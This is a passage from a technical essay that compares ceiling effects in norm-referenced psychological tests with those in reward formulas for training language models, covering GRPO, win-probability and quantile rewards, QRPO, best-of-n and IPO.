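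Above-level testing avoids much of this work by using an existing test for older people. In the 1970s, the psychologist Julian Stanley devised a "talent search" in which seventh- and eighth-grade pupils, most of them aged 12 to 14, took the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The Davidson Institute, an organisation for gifted pupils, says above-level tests are used because such pupils get everything or almost everything right on tests for their own age. Hundreds of thousands of pupils around the world now take above-level tests each year.

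Stanley's approach also produced one of the longest-running studies of talent, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people in five cohorts. Wai and Brown explain that the researchers found four of the cohorts by giving seventh-graders the SAT, which had enough "measurement headroom" to distinguish exceptional pupils from one another. The researchers could then connect differences in those early scores to patents, publications and university tenure decades later.

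However, a score on an older pupil's test may not mean quite the same thing for a younger pupil. Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016), in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, compared gifted middle-school pupils with the older pupils for whom the tests were written. On one battery of school tests, questions that were hard for one group were mostly hard for the other. On the mathematics section of the SAT, high-school students worked faster and knew more of the content than gifted middle-school pupils of similar general ability. The researchers conclude that most questions work alike for both ages, but that some may not, depending on what a pupil's school has taught.

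### Putting different tests on one scale

Scores on the harder fifth-grade test can't be compared directly with scores on the fourth-grade test. Testers solve this problem by linking, which uses questions or test-takers that the tests share to place scores from tests of different difficulty on one scale.

Suppose a fourth-grade test and a fifth-grade test share ten questions. The questions' average difficulty is 1.5 on the fourth-grade scale, where zero is the average fourth-grader's ability, and 0.3 on the fifth-grade scale, where zero is the average fifth-grader's. Because the questions are the same, the average fifth-grader must be 1.2 points above the average fourth-grader. Adding 1.2 to any ability on the fifth-grade scale converts it to the fourth-grade scale. Flynn used the same idea to compare old and new intelligence tests, but relied on people who had taken both tests instead of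 shared questions.

A tester can repeat this step from grade to grade to build a scale that runs from early primary school to the end of secondary school, without giving any pupil a test that is far too hard or too easy. But the errors accumulate. If each link is off by about 0.1 points, and the errors are independent, a chain of four links is off by about 0.2. The method also assumes that the shared questions are equally difficult for equally able pupils in both grades, which Warne and colleagues found to be only mostly true. If fifth-grade teachers have just taught fractions, their pupils will do better on shared questions about fractions, and the link will overstate their general ability.

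What the scale measures can also change from grade to grade. Reporting mathematical ability as a single number implies that a pupil who moves from long division to algebra has gained more of the same ability. Shared questions between neighbouring grades cannot establish this, however many there are.

### Tests that adapt to the pupil

An adaptive test starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the pupil's ability and picks the next question to match, so the questions get harder after a correct answer and easier after a mistake. The test ends when the estimate is precise enough or the pupil has answered a set number of questions.

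Matching questions to the pupil's ability makes each answer more informative. The fixed five-question test yields 0.18 units of information about a pupil of ability 4, while five questions of difficulty 4 would yield 1.25, about seven times as much. But an adaptive test can only use the questions in its bank. If the hardest available ones have a difficulty of 2, five of them yield 0.52, and a pupil who gets them all right still has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Adaptive testing makes better use of existing questions, but the publisher still has to write and calibrate harder ones.

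Schneider and Krüger gave both kinds of test to 36 pupils aged 12 to 14 from a programme for the mathematically gifted in Germany. Each child took the WISC-V, a widely used intelligence test with fixed questions, and the AID 3, whose parts are mostly adaptive. The adaptive test was more efficient. On one pattern-arranging task, the WISC-V has up to 13 problems, while the AID 3 has 30 but a child typically works through only about six. The researchers suspect that easy problems can distort scores as well as waste time, since a bored child's score may reflect attention or conscientiousness more than reasoning.

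The adaptive test, the AID 3, had a ceiling too. The children reached the highest possible score on 5.6 per cent of its parts, compared with 5.7 per cent for the WISC-V. The group was small, and the two tests don't measure exactly the same abilities. The similarity may also come from the scoring, because neither test reports differences beyond about three standard deviations above the average. Results on an adaptive test will bunch at the top if the norm tables end there, however well the questions are chosen.

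### Norms beyond the norm group

Publishers can extend the tables. On the American WISC-V, each part has an average score of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a maximum of 19. The gifted-education community asked for a higher maximum, and the publisher responded with extended norms. *Technical Report #6 Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes these norms, which raise the maximum to 28 for single parts and to 210 for the IQ scores that combine them.

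The extension needed no new questions, because young children had often reached the old maximum of 19 with plenty of questions left. A child who has just turned six gets a 19 in vocabulary with 31 or 32 points out of 54. Further points did not raise the score under the old tables, but the new ones go up to 28 for that child. A child who has just turned ten needs 43 or 44 points for a 19 and gets only a 24 for full marks. The extension helps the older child less because fewer points remain above a 19, as Raiford and colleagues acknowledge.

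The tables can separate children who received the same score under the old norms. Psychologists working with gifted children supplied 108 cases, and 43 per cent of these children gained points on their overall IQ. The average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, and the highest from 156 to 162.

The higher scores are hard to interpret. An IQ indicates how rare a performance is, and the norm group of 2,200 children included only 16 who scored 150 or more on any of the combined scales. By the bell curve, one child in 20 million has an overall IQ of 180 or higher, so a norm group would need tens of millions of children to check that figure by counting. For 210, the same curve gives about one in nine trillion, and far fewer than nine trillion people have ever lived. The highest score on any combined scale among the 108 gifted children was 180.

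An extended score can still put two children in the right order, since the one with the higher score answered more questions correctly, but the size of the gap between them is less certain. At a score of 120, a publisher can check the bell curve against hundreds of children. Near the top of the extended table there are no children to check it against, so the scores depend on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

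## Which rewards are norm-referenced

Developers of language models, like publishers of intelligence tests, choose how to turn a performance into a score, and their choice can hide differences among very good performances. Only some formulas for rewarding a policy hide these differences, even among formulas that use the same reference.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts rewards by their source, their format and whether the judge scores one output at a time or compares two. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores single outputs, but its scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so the last distinction does not separate criterion-referenced from norm-referenced scores. For finding ceilings, how the formula uses the reference is more useful. In this table, y is the policy's output, y₀ is an output of the comparison reference, y* is a stored answer and r is the judge's score.

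| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Difference | r(y) − r(y₀) |
| Standard score within a group | (r(y) − group mean) / group standard deviation |
| Win probability | P(y beats y₀) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y₀)) |
| Quantile | share of reference outputs with r(y₀) ≤ r(y) |
| Agreement | 1 if y matches y*, otherwise 0 |
| Tests or rubric | share of the stated criteria that y meets |

### Subtracting the reference's score

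A difference reward is simply the policy's lead over the reference, yet the reference has no effect on the average training step. To see why, take a single prompt. The policy's expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, and the sum covers all possible outputs. Training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest:

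∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)].

The second form is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, and it follows because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y). An algorithm called REINFORCE uses it to estimate the gradient from samples, as Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*. It draws an output, scores it and adjusts the parameters in proportion to the score. If the developer subtracts a constant b from every reward, the gradient changes by

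−b Σ ∇π(y) = −b ∇ Σ π(y) = −b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so no adjustment can raise them all. The constant can differ between prompts and can be the reference's reward, as long as it doesn't depend on which output the policy produces.

Suppose a policy writes an excellent summary, worth 4 points, 20 per cent of the time and a plain one, worth 3 points, the rest of the time. Its only parameter is the log odds of writing the excellent one. Each excellent summary pushes this parameter up by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and each plain one pushes it down by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The average push is 0.2 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.16. If the developer subtracts the score of a reference worth 3 points, the pushes become 0.8 up and 0, and the average is still 0.16. If the reference is worth −10 points, the pushes become 11.2 up and 2.6 down, and the average is still 0.16.

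The difference reward therefore adds no ceiling, because a one-point improvement still raises the reward by one point however far the policy is ahead of the reference. A very weak reference does make training noisier. The updates in the last case vary about 17 times as much from sample to sample as they do with the reference that scores 3 points.

Zhang and Ranganath trained models with and without subtracting the score of one reference output, freshly drawn each time. With a β of 0.001 on one set of conversations, the policy beat its starting model 52 per cent of the time with the subtraction and 70 per cent without it. They attribute the general benefit of leaving it out to lower variance, but on another dataset, with a β of 0.1, the subtraction raised the win rate from 67 to 73 per cent.

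### Grading on the policy's own curve

A better number to subtract is one close to the policy's own average reward. PPO estimates this with a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) as a cheaper alternative. The policy writes a group of outputs for each question, 64 in that project, and each output's reward becomes

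A = (r − mean) / sd,

where the mean and the standard deviation (sd) are those of the group's rewards. This is the formula for a standard score on a spelling test, with the policy's own current outputs as the norm group.

This norm group never goes out of date. Four outputs with raw rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get standard scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four outputs with raw rewards of 101, 102, 103 and 104. The standard scores don't show that the policy has improved, just as renormed IQ scores didn't show the Flynn effect. But the best output in each group still gets the highest score, which is enough for training to continue.

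Subtracting the mean is almost harmless. The mean includes the output's own reward, so it isn't quite a constant, but for a group of 16 this only shrinks the average step to 15/16 of its size. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the judge's scores for 16 excellent outputs differ by a few hundredths of a point, the division rescales them to a standard deviation of 1, even if the differences are only judging errors. If all the rewards are identical, the standard deviation is zero. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a minimum denominator, so that every output scores zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

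The standard score also has a maximum, which is √15 (about 3.9) for a group of 16. If 15 outputs get a raw reward of 0, the other output scores 3.9 whether its raw reward is 1 or 100. The score therefore doesn't show the size of the lead, but the model can still improve. As training makes such outputs more common, they become part of the norm group, and later outputs have to beat them to stand out.

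GRPO can also turn a criterion-referenced mark into a norm-referenced reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, then standardises these marks. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores 0.26 and the wrong one scores −3.9. When all 16 are correct, they all score zero. This ceiling comes from the raw reward, which has no mark higher than "correct".

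A single model can be trained on several kinds of raw reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran test cases on code. They judged helpfulness with a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of outputs, and safety with one trained on outputs labelled "safe" or "unsafe" for 106,000 prompts. GRPO then standardised the rewards within groups of 16, which made all of them norm-referenced, although only the helpfulness scores were norm-referenced as raw rewards.

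### Putting the reference inside the sigmoid

The win probability is the sigmoid of the lead used in the difference reward. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, the reference's score no longer drops out of the gradient. In the earlier example of a policy with excellent and plain summaries, the excellent summary wins 62 per cent of the time against a reference scoring 3.5 points and the plain one wins 38 per cent, and the average push towards the excellent one is 0.039. Against a reference scoring −1, they win 99.3 and 98.2 per cent of the time, and the average push falls to 0.002.

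The Bradley–Terry model puts no upper limit on quality, so a reward that stays between 0 and 1 must at some point rise less for the same gain in quality. A quantile reward has an even harder limit, because any output that scores at least as well as the best reference output gets exactly 1.

In theory, GRPO could undo the squeeze. In a group of two, it would convert win probabilities of 0.993 and 0.982 to standard scores of 1 and −1, the same scores the difference reward would give. But this requires a judge that gives precise probabilities. If the judge gives only wins and losses, both outputs will usually get a raw reward of 1, so there will be no difference for GRPO to amplify.

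### Matching an answer or meeting a standard

An agreement reward compares the output with a stored reference answer. In its simplest form, given in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent apart from formatting and 0 otherwise. An agreement reward can penalise an output for differing from the reference even when the output is better, whereas a win-probability reward gives a better output little extra reward.

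Shao and colleagues studied machine translation systems that write all the words of a sentence at once. Developers usually train these systems by comparing each word with the word in the same position in a human translation. One system's "I have to get up and start working" meant much the same as the human version, but it incurred a large penalty because the words didn't line up. Training might then push the system towards "I have to up up start start working", which matches more positions but is worse English. Rewards for the whole sentence penalize misaligned words less. One such reward is BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference. But an exact copy of the reference still gets the highest BLEU score, even if a better translation exists.

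The penalty does no harm when nothing can beat the reference. If the answer to a sum is 42, an output of 42 is correct whoever wrote the answer key, so the reward is really criterion-referenced. Such a reward also leaves the policy free to work out the answer in its own way. DeepSeek's researchers rewarded an early version of R1 only for correct results and for following a required format, partly because they thought imitating human reasoning would limit the model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

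Rewards for open-ended answers are harder to classify. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a method in which a language model judge scores the policy's output from 1 to 10 after reading a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model. An output better than the reference might get a 10 or lose marks for differing from it, depending on how the judge uses the reference. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes VeriFree, a method in which the reward is the probability that the policy would give the reference answer after its reasoning. Reasoning that leads to a better answer would make the reference answer less likely and so lower the reward.

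Matching needs a judge too, because two answers can be equivalent without being identical. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested programs and language models as judges on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. A rule-based program classified 86 per cent of the numerical answers correctly but only 52 per cent of the free-text ones, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best language model classified 96 per cent of all the answers correctly. On a separate set of 1,000 disputed answers, the highest accuracy was 88 per cent.

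Tests and rubrics are criterion-referenced because they score an output without comparing it with others. A program can run unit tests on code, and a judge can go through a list of criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, as test designers do with questions. However, an output that meets every criterion can't score any higher.

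### Whether preference data allow anything else

Zhang and Ranganath argue that a developer with only preference data, such as the labellers' choices in RLHF, must use a norm-referenced evaluation. They set two conditions for scoring a policy in a way that respects the data.

The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the policy and the reference each always write the same output. The policy's score must then be h(P), where P is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's output to the reference's and h is any strictly increasing function. Without this condition, a policy could get a high score for outputs that the judge dislikes.

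Under the second rule, prevalence-consistency, a policy that writes one output 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent must score 0.7 times the first output's score plus 0.3 times the other's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of reference outputs. Without this rule, the score could depend heavily on outputs that the policy hardly ever writes.

Preference-consistency fixes the score for each combination of a prompt and two outputs, and prevalence-consistency fixes how to combine those scores. Only one kind of formula meets both conditions:

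score = average of h(P(y beats y₀)),

taken over the prompts, the policy's outputs and the reference's outputs. The ordinary win rate is the case where h(P) = P.

Under the proof's conditions, the reward must involve comparison with a reference, but it need not have the ordinary win rate's ceiling. The developer can choose the log odds, h(P) = log(P / (1 − P)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the difference reward, which has no upper limit. The conditions don't determine which h is best. With the ordinary win rate, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent adds ten times as much reward as a rise from 98 to 99 per cent. With the log odds, the rise from 98 to 99 per cent adds 1.7 times as much as the rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

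Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that win probabilities can't show how much an improvement matters. People will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If they choose the better text 99 per cent of the time in both cases, every h gives the two improvements the same score. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which outputs people prefer can always pick the best model.

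Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one output with another. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, which took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing between the outputs. For a question about data structures, one output was a proper list and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the recorded value of the improvement was 6.34. For a question about the term "nuclear family", where both answers were adequate, it was 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model has an advantage in this test because it was trained on amounts, but the result suggests that they are more than noise.

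Payments are still norm-referenced because they measure the difference between two outputs, which can be as large for two dangerous answers as for two excellent ones. The "safe" and "unsafe" labels used for R1 give absolute information, which weakens Zhang and Ranganath's argument. Suppose a policy and its reference both always give unsafe advice, but the policy writes better and wins 90 per cent of the time. Despite this high win rate, its share of safe outputs is zero. The share of safe outputs violates preference-consistency because it doesn't depend on P, but that condition is compelling only when no information besides preferences is available.

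A developer with both kinds of information can require safety first and then use comparisons to rank the safe outputs, as a licensing board could set a pass mark and then rank those who passed. This helps most at the lower end of the scale, because a judge who can recognise an unsafe answer may still be unable to tell how good an excellent one is.

### Where a ceiling can sit

A policy that has surpassed its reference can run into a ceiling in the scale, in the set of comparisons or in the judge.

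The ceiling comes from the reward scale when the formula gives nearly the same reward to outputs that the judge can tell apart. Win probabilities and quantiles have this problem. If the judge scores each output, the developer can remove the ceiling by using the difference between scores instead.

When the ceiling is in the set of comparisons, the opponents are so weak that the policy wins almost every time. Changing the formula then helps little, because only the rare losses separate a good output from an excellent one. And if the judge mistakenly picks the wrong output once in 100 comparisons, the policy can't win more than 99 per cent of them, however good it becomes. The developer needs stronger opponents, which could be the policy's own outputs. Tests that the policy always passes cause a similar problem, since a question in the Rasch model has the same role as an opponent.

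The judge sets the ceiling when it can't tell an excellent output from a superb one. It then chooses between them more or less at random, and neither a new formula nor a new opponent can recover the difference. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, so it also tests retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10 per cent of older data.

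A summarisation model that wins 99 per cent of its comparisons could have reached any of these ceilings. Its developer can narrow down the cause by asking the judge to compare pairs of the new model's own summaries. If the judge reliably picks the better summary, and not just the longer one, it can still guide training, and the developer should change the formula or the opponents. If its choices are no better than chance, the summaries may be equally good, or the judge may be unable to tell them apart, and the developer would need a better judge to find out which.

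## What happens when the policy outgrows a fixed reference

A developer who keeps the same reference throughout training repeatedly gives the policy the same test. Because the Bradley–Terry and Rasch formulas match, that test amounts to a single question whose difficulty is the reference's quality.

Comparing the policy with a reference it nearly always beats reveals little about the policy's strength, just as a very easy test question reveals little about a student's ability. Each verdict carries p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the log-odds that the policy wins, where p is the probability of a win, so the information approaches zero as p approaches 1.

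### What an easy opponent costs

Developers often express the gap between two models on the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry scale in smaller units. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

| Elo lead | Win rate | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 300 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 900 |
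| 800 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 7,700 |

The last column shows how many comparisons it takes to estimate the lead with a standard error of 20 Elo points. A summarisation model that wins 99 comparisons in 100 leads its reference by about 800 points. Detecting a small gain in this model takes about 25 times as many comparisons as in one that is level with its reference. Each further 400 points of lead multiplies the number of comparisons by about ten.

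The same thing happens during training. Suppose the developer uses GRPO with groups of 16 outputs and rewards each output with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When all 16 outputs win, their rewards are identical, so their standard scores are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens in 22 per cent of groups at a lead of 400 points and in 85 per cent at 800 points.

These figures assume a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the judge also mistakenly records the opposite verdict in 5 per cent of comparisons, the developer loses about a fifth of the information when the models are level. At an 800-point lead, about five in six recorded losses are mistakes, and the developer loses six-sevenths of the information. With this judge, detecting a small gain at that lead takes about 144 times as many comparisons as it does against an equal opponent, rather than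 25 times as many.

### A record of nothing but wins

If the policy wins 100 comparisons out of 100, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its lead is infinite, just as the estimate of ability is for a pupil with full marks. A policy with a lead of 800 points would win 100 in a row 37 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 1,200 points would do so 90 per cent of the time. Small leads are unlikely, since a policy with a lead below about 600 points would have under a 5 per cent chance of winning all 100.

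In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. published a condition that a set of results must meet to give finite estimates. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, at least one player in each group must have beaten a player in the other (*Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, 2023). *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Ernst Zermelo with a proof as early as 1929 and notes that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

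A single undefeated player breaks the condition, and so does a group that never loses to anyone outside it. For example, three recent versions of a policy might sometimes beat one another, as might three old models, while no old model ever beats a recent version. The developer can then estimate the distances within each group but not the distance between the groups. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use graphs to work out what can still be estimated from such a record.

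*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes an adjustment of the win and loss counts that always produces a finite estimate, but the estimate then depends on the adjustment. If the developer adds half a win and half a loss to 100 straight wins, the estimated lead is about 920 Elo points. If she adds a tenth of each, it is 1,200.

An opponent of intermediate strength is a better fix because it supplies real losses. If the reference is 800 points below the policy and a third model is halfway between them, about 3,700 comparisons, split between the two gaps, would measure the whole lead as precisely as 7,700 direct comparisons. This works only if the Bradley–Terry model holds across all three models, so that the two gaps add up to the whole lead.

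### Ranking outputs among the reference's own

So far the reward has come from a single comparison. A quantile reward uses many reference outputs, which makes it more precise, but it also has a maximum of 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) builds a training method, QRPO, around this reward. The reward q(y) is the share of the reference's outputs that score no higher than y, and the same model serves as comparison reference and KL anchor.

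Matrenok and colleagues chose quantiles because the formula for the best policy includes a number that is hard to estimate with ordinary rewards. To make the probabilities sum to 1, the formula divides by the partition function Z, which is the average of e^(reward/β) over the anchor's outputs. With ordinary rewards, rare outputs with very high scores dominate this average. The researchers calculate that if the rewards follow a bell curve and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

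Quantiles make Z easy to calculate. A tenth of the reference's outputs lie in its top tenth, a tenth in the next and so on, so q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like. The average is then an integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = anchor(y) × e^(q(y)/β) / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

This formula limits how much any output can gain. The highest possible value of q is 1, so an output's probability can rise by a factor of at most

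e^(1/β) / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)] = 1 / [β(1 − e^(−1/β))],

which is almost exactly 1/β when β is small. With β at 0.1, no output can become more than about ten times as likely as it was under the anchor. The top tenth of the anchor's outputs would make up 63 per cent of the best policy's outputs, and the top hundredth would make up 9.5 per cent. An output that the anchor writes once in a million attempts could at most become a once-in-100,000 output, whether it is slightly better than everything else or far better.

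Raw scores have no such limit. With β at 0.1, each extra point of score multiplies an output's odds by about 22,000, so a large enough lead in score can make even the rarest output the most likely one.

A developer can loosen the limit by lowering β. At β = 0.001, an output can become a thousand times as likely as under the reference. But small errors in measuring the top quantiles then matter a great deal, because an output at the 99th percentile would become about 22 times rarer than under the reference. To favor the right outputs, the developer would have to measure quantiles to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

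The limit of 1/β also depends on using the same model as both the comparison reference and the anchor. Suppose the reference is so weak that every anchor output beats all of the reference's outputs. Then every anchor output has a quantile of 1 and gets the same multiplier, so the best policy is the anchor itself.

### Training on outputs that all win

QRPO doesn't need the policy to write its own training outputs. It can use stored outputs from any source, including a stronger model. For each one, it adjusts the policy until the logarithm of the output's probability, relative to the anchor, reaches a target:

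log(π(y) / anchor(y)) → (q(y) − β log Z) / β.

With β at 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so outputs above the 77th percentile become more likely and the rest less likely. An output that beats everything the reference produces has a q of 1, so its target is log(1/β), or about 2.3, which corresponds to the tenfold limit.

When every stored output beats every reference output, the stored outputs all have the same target, so training raises the probability of a good output as much as that of a superb one. The model learns to imitate the stored outputs, much as in supervised fine-tuning, except that training stops raising their probability after a tenfold increase. Any improvement comes from the quality of those outputs, not from the reward.

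The QRPO experiments came close to this situation. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two kinds of data and varied how many reference outputs they used to estimate each quantile. When the reference had generated the training outputs, using more reference outputs steadily improved the trained policy. When a stronger model had generated them, one or three reference outputs were enough, and more barely helped. Few reference outputs scored close to the stronger model's outputs, so adding more did little to distinguish the stronger model's better outputs from its merely good ones.

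Training with QRPO still worked on data from the stronger model. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with another model's, rose from 18.1 to 50.6 per cent. Imitating the better stored answers raised it only to 23.0 per cent. So QRPO did much more than imitate, even though Matrenok and colleagues used a single reference output per prompt on this dataset, which reduces the quantile to a win or a loss.

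The likely reason is that some of the stored outputs lost. Preference datasets include rejected answers as well as chosen ones. In one dataset the researchers examined, the chosen answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. The losing answers provide a contrast that would be missing if every answer won. When β is 0.0003, the value that gave the best chat results, and each prompt has one reference output, training initially pushes the model away from a losing answer about 400 times as strongly as it pushes it towards a winning one.

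When training mainly pushes a model away from bad outputs, nothing in the loss controls where the freed probability goes. In runs with small values of β, the model improved rapidly and then degraded sharply. The researchers also acknowledge that quantiles become less informative when a model improves far beyond its reference, and they suggest updating the reference as training proceeds.

### Choosing the best of many

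A developer can get better outputs from the reference without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the reference writes n outputs for a prompt, and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove that this procedure wins at most n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with single outputs from the same reference.

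Leaving ties aside, the figure follows from symmetry. The n outputs to choose from and the opponent's single output all come from the same model, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best. The chosen output loses only when the opponent's is the best, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

The win rate is thus 90 per cent with 9 outputs, 99 per cent with 99 and 99.9 per cent with 999. Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.3, 3.6 and 5.9 for those three numbers. The steps from 9 outputs to 99 and from 99 to 999 move the policy about equally far from the reference, but the first adds nine percentage points to the win rate and the second adds less than one.

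Best-of-n has a limit like QRPO's. It makes an output at quantile q about nq^(n−1) times as likely as before, a factor that can't exceed n. Best-of-n is also the exact solution when the reward is the logarithm of the quantile and β is 1/(n − 1). Matrenok and colleagues use this to interpret their method as an approximation of best-of-n with n equal to 1/β + 1, or 11 when β is 0.1.

In best-of-n, an output's gain depends only on its rank among the reference's outputs. With a good judge, the quality of the chosen output depends on what the reference can write. Sampling more outputs can make the result worse if the judge is poor. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, applied best-of-n to 1,319 school mathematics problems, using three reference models and a reward model as the judge. As n grew, the reward model's scores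 for the chosen answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

Comparing each policy output with the best of several reference samples can also make a weak reference harder to beat. An output at the reference's 99th percentile beats a single reference sample 99 per cent of the time, but it beats the best of 69 only half the time. An output at the 99.9th percentile beats the best of 69 about 93 per cent of the time. The gap between the two outputs' win rates therefore grows from 0.9 percentage points to 43. But once the policy's outputs are better than anything the reference can write, they beat the best of any number of samples, so their win rates no longer differ.

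### Removing the bound

Win probabilities and quantiles both stop at 1, so one might replace them with something that doesn't. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the two options within one objective:

average of Ψ(p) − β × KL(policy ‖ anchor),

where p is the probability that the policy's output beats an opponent's and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as in ordinary RLHF. If Ψ is the identity, so that Ψ(p) = p, the reward is the win probability itself. The researchers call the second version identity preference optimisation, or IPO.

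IPO's exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also sets out, is the usual formula with the win probability p as the reward. With β at 0.1, this reward raises the odds of an output that always wins, relative to one that wins 99 per cent of the time, by only 11 per cent. If the reward were the log odds of winning, the increase would be infinite.

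Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this a fault of the log odds. If one output always beats another, the log odds are infinite, so the best policy never produces the losing output, whatever the value of β, and the anchor has no influence. Small samples make this worse, because an output that would win 80 per cent of the time in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of winning five comparisons out of five. Training on those five comparisons would then eliminate the other output.

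The log odds magnify errors even when no output has a perfect record. Suppose the developer overestimates a win probability by half a percentage point, and β is 0.1. With the identity, the mistake multiplies the output's odds by 1.05, whatever the true probability. With the log odds, it multiplies them by 1.22 if the true probability is 50 per cent, and by more than a thousand if it is 99 per cent. The log odds restore the reward for progress near the top, but they also greatly magnify measurement errors there.

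RLHF has used the log odds for years without constant failures. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is because reward models don't fit the data perfectly. A perfect fit to a record of only wins would require infinite scores, but developers restrain the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the anchor keeps some influence. Direct preference optimisation lacks this protection because it trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

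A developer who keeps the identity mapping can widen the gaps between good outputs by comparing them with a stronger reference. Two outputs with scores of 4.6 and 5.6 win 99.0 and 99.6 per cent of the time against a reference that scores 0. With β at 0.1, the odds of the better output relative to the other rise by 6 per cent. Against a reference that scores 5.1, the two outputs win 38 and 62 per cent of the time, and those odds rise nearly twelvefold.

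*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for IPO. Under certain conditions on the preferences, drawing opponents more often from the better outputs always widens the gaps the policy learns. The conditions hold, for example, when a few good outputs compete with one another and all of them easily beat a long tail of bad ones. The drawback is less variety, because the policy concentrates on fewer outputs.

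Zhang and Ranganath proved that every reference leads to the same best policy when there is no KL penalty. But when the penalty applies and the reward is the win probability, a weak reference gives a policy that stays closer to the anchor and distinguishes less between good outputs.

### When rescaling is enough

None of these formulas loses information if the developer knows the win probabilities exactly. Taking the log odds of 0.990 and 0.996 recovers the scores of 4.6 and 5.6, and GRPO's standard scores would also separate the two outputs. With exact probabilities, the developer can correct for the flat part of the sigmoid in one line of code.

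This doesn't work for all-or-nothing verdicts, because both outputs will usually get a 1. The developer could average many verdicts, but separating the two averages by two standard errors would take about 1,400 verdicts per output. With a reference halfway between the outputs in quality, it would take about 31 per output.

A quantile reward scores an output by the fraction of reference outputs it beats. In principle, it can distinguish an output at the 99.9th percentile from one at the 99.99th. Matrenok and colleagues list a transformation that would widen the gap by converting quantiles to positions on a bell curve, which would put these two outputs 3.1 and 3.7 standard deviations above the average. But they used at most 20 reference outputs per prompt. With 20, the estimated quantile moves in steps of 0.05, and every output that beats all 20 gets a 1, which the transformation would turn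 into infinity. Separating the 99.9th percentile from the 99.99th would take thousands of reference outputs per prompt.

Milder transformations don't help much. The researchers show that any transformation that always increases and remains finite at 1 leads to the same best policy as the plain quantile once β is small enough, provided the developer adjusts β to the new scale. Squaring the quantile, for instance, changes the course of training more than the final policy.

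The arithmetic limit applies when the verdicts are noisy, few or all-or-nothing, as most human judgments and many judgments by language models are. A reward model's scores are estimates from such verdicts, even though they look exact. If its training data contained only easy wins over weak outputs, the difference between scores of 4.6 and 5.6 may be an extrapolation that none of the verdicts support.

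### A fixed reference that still helped

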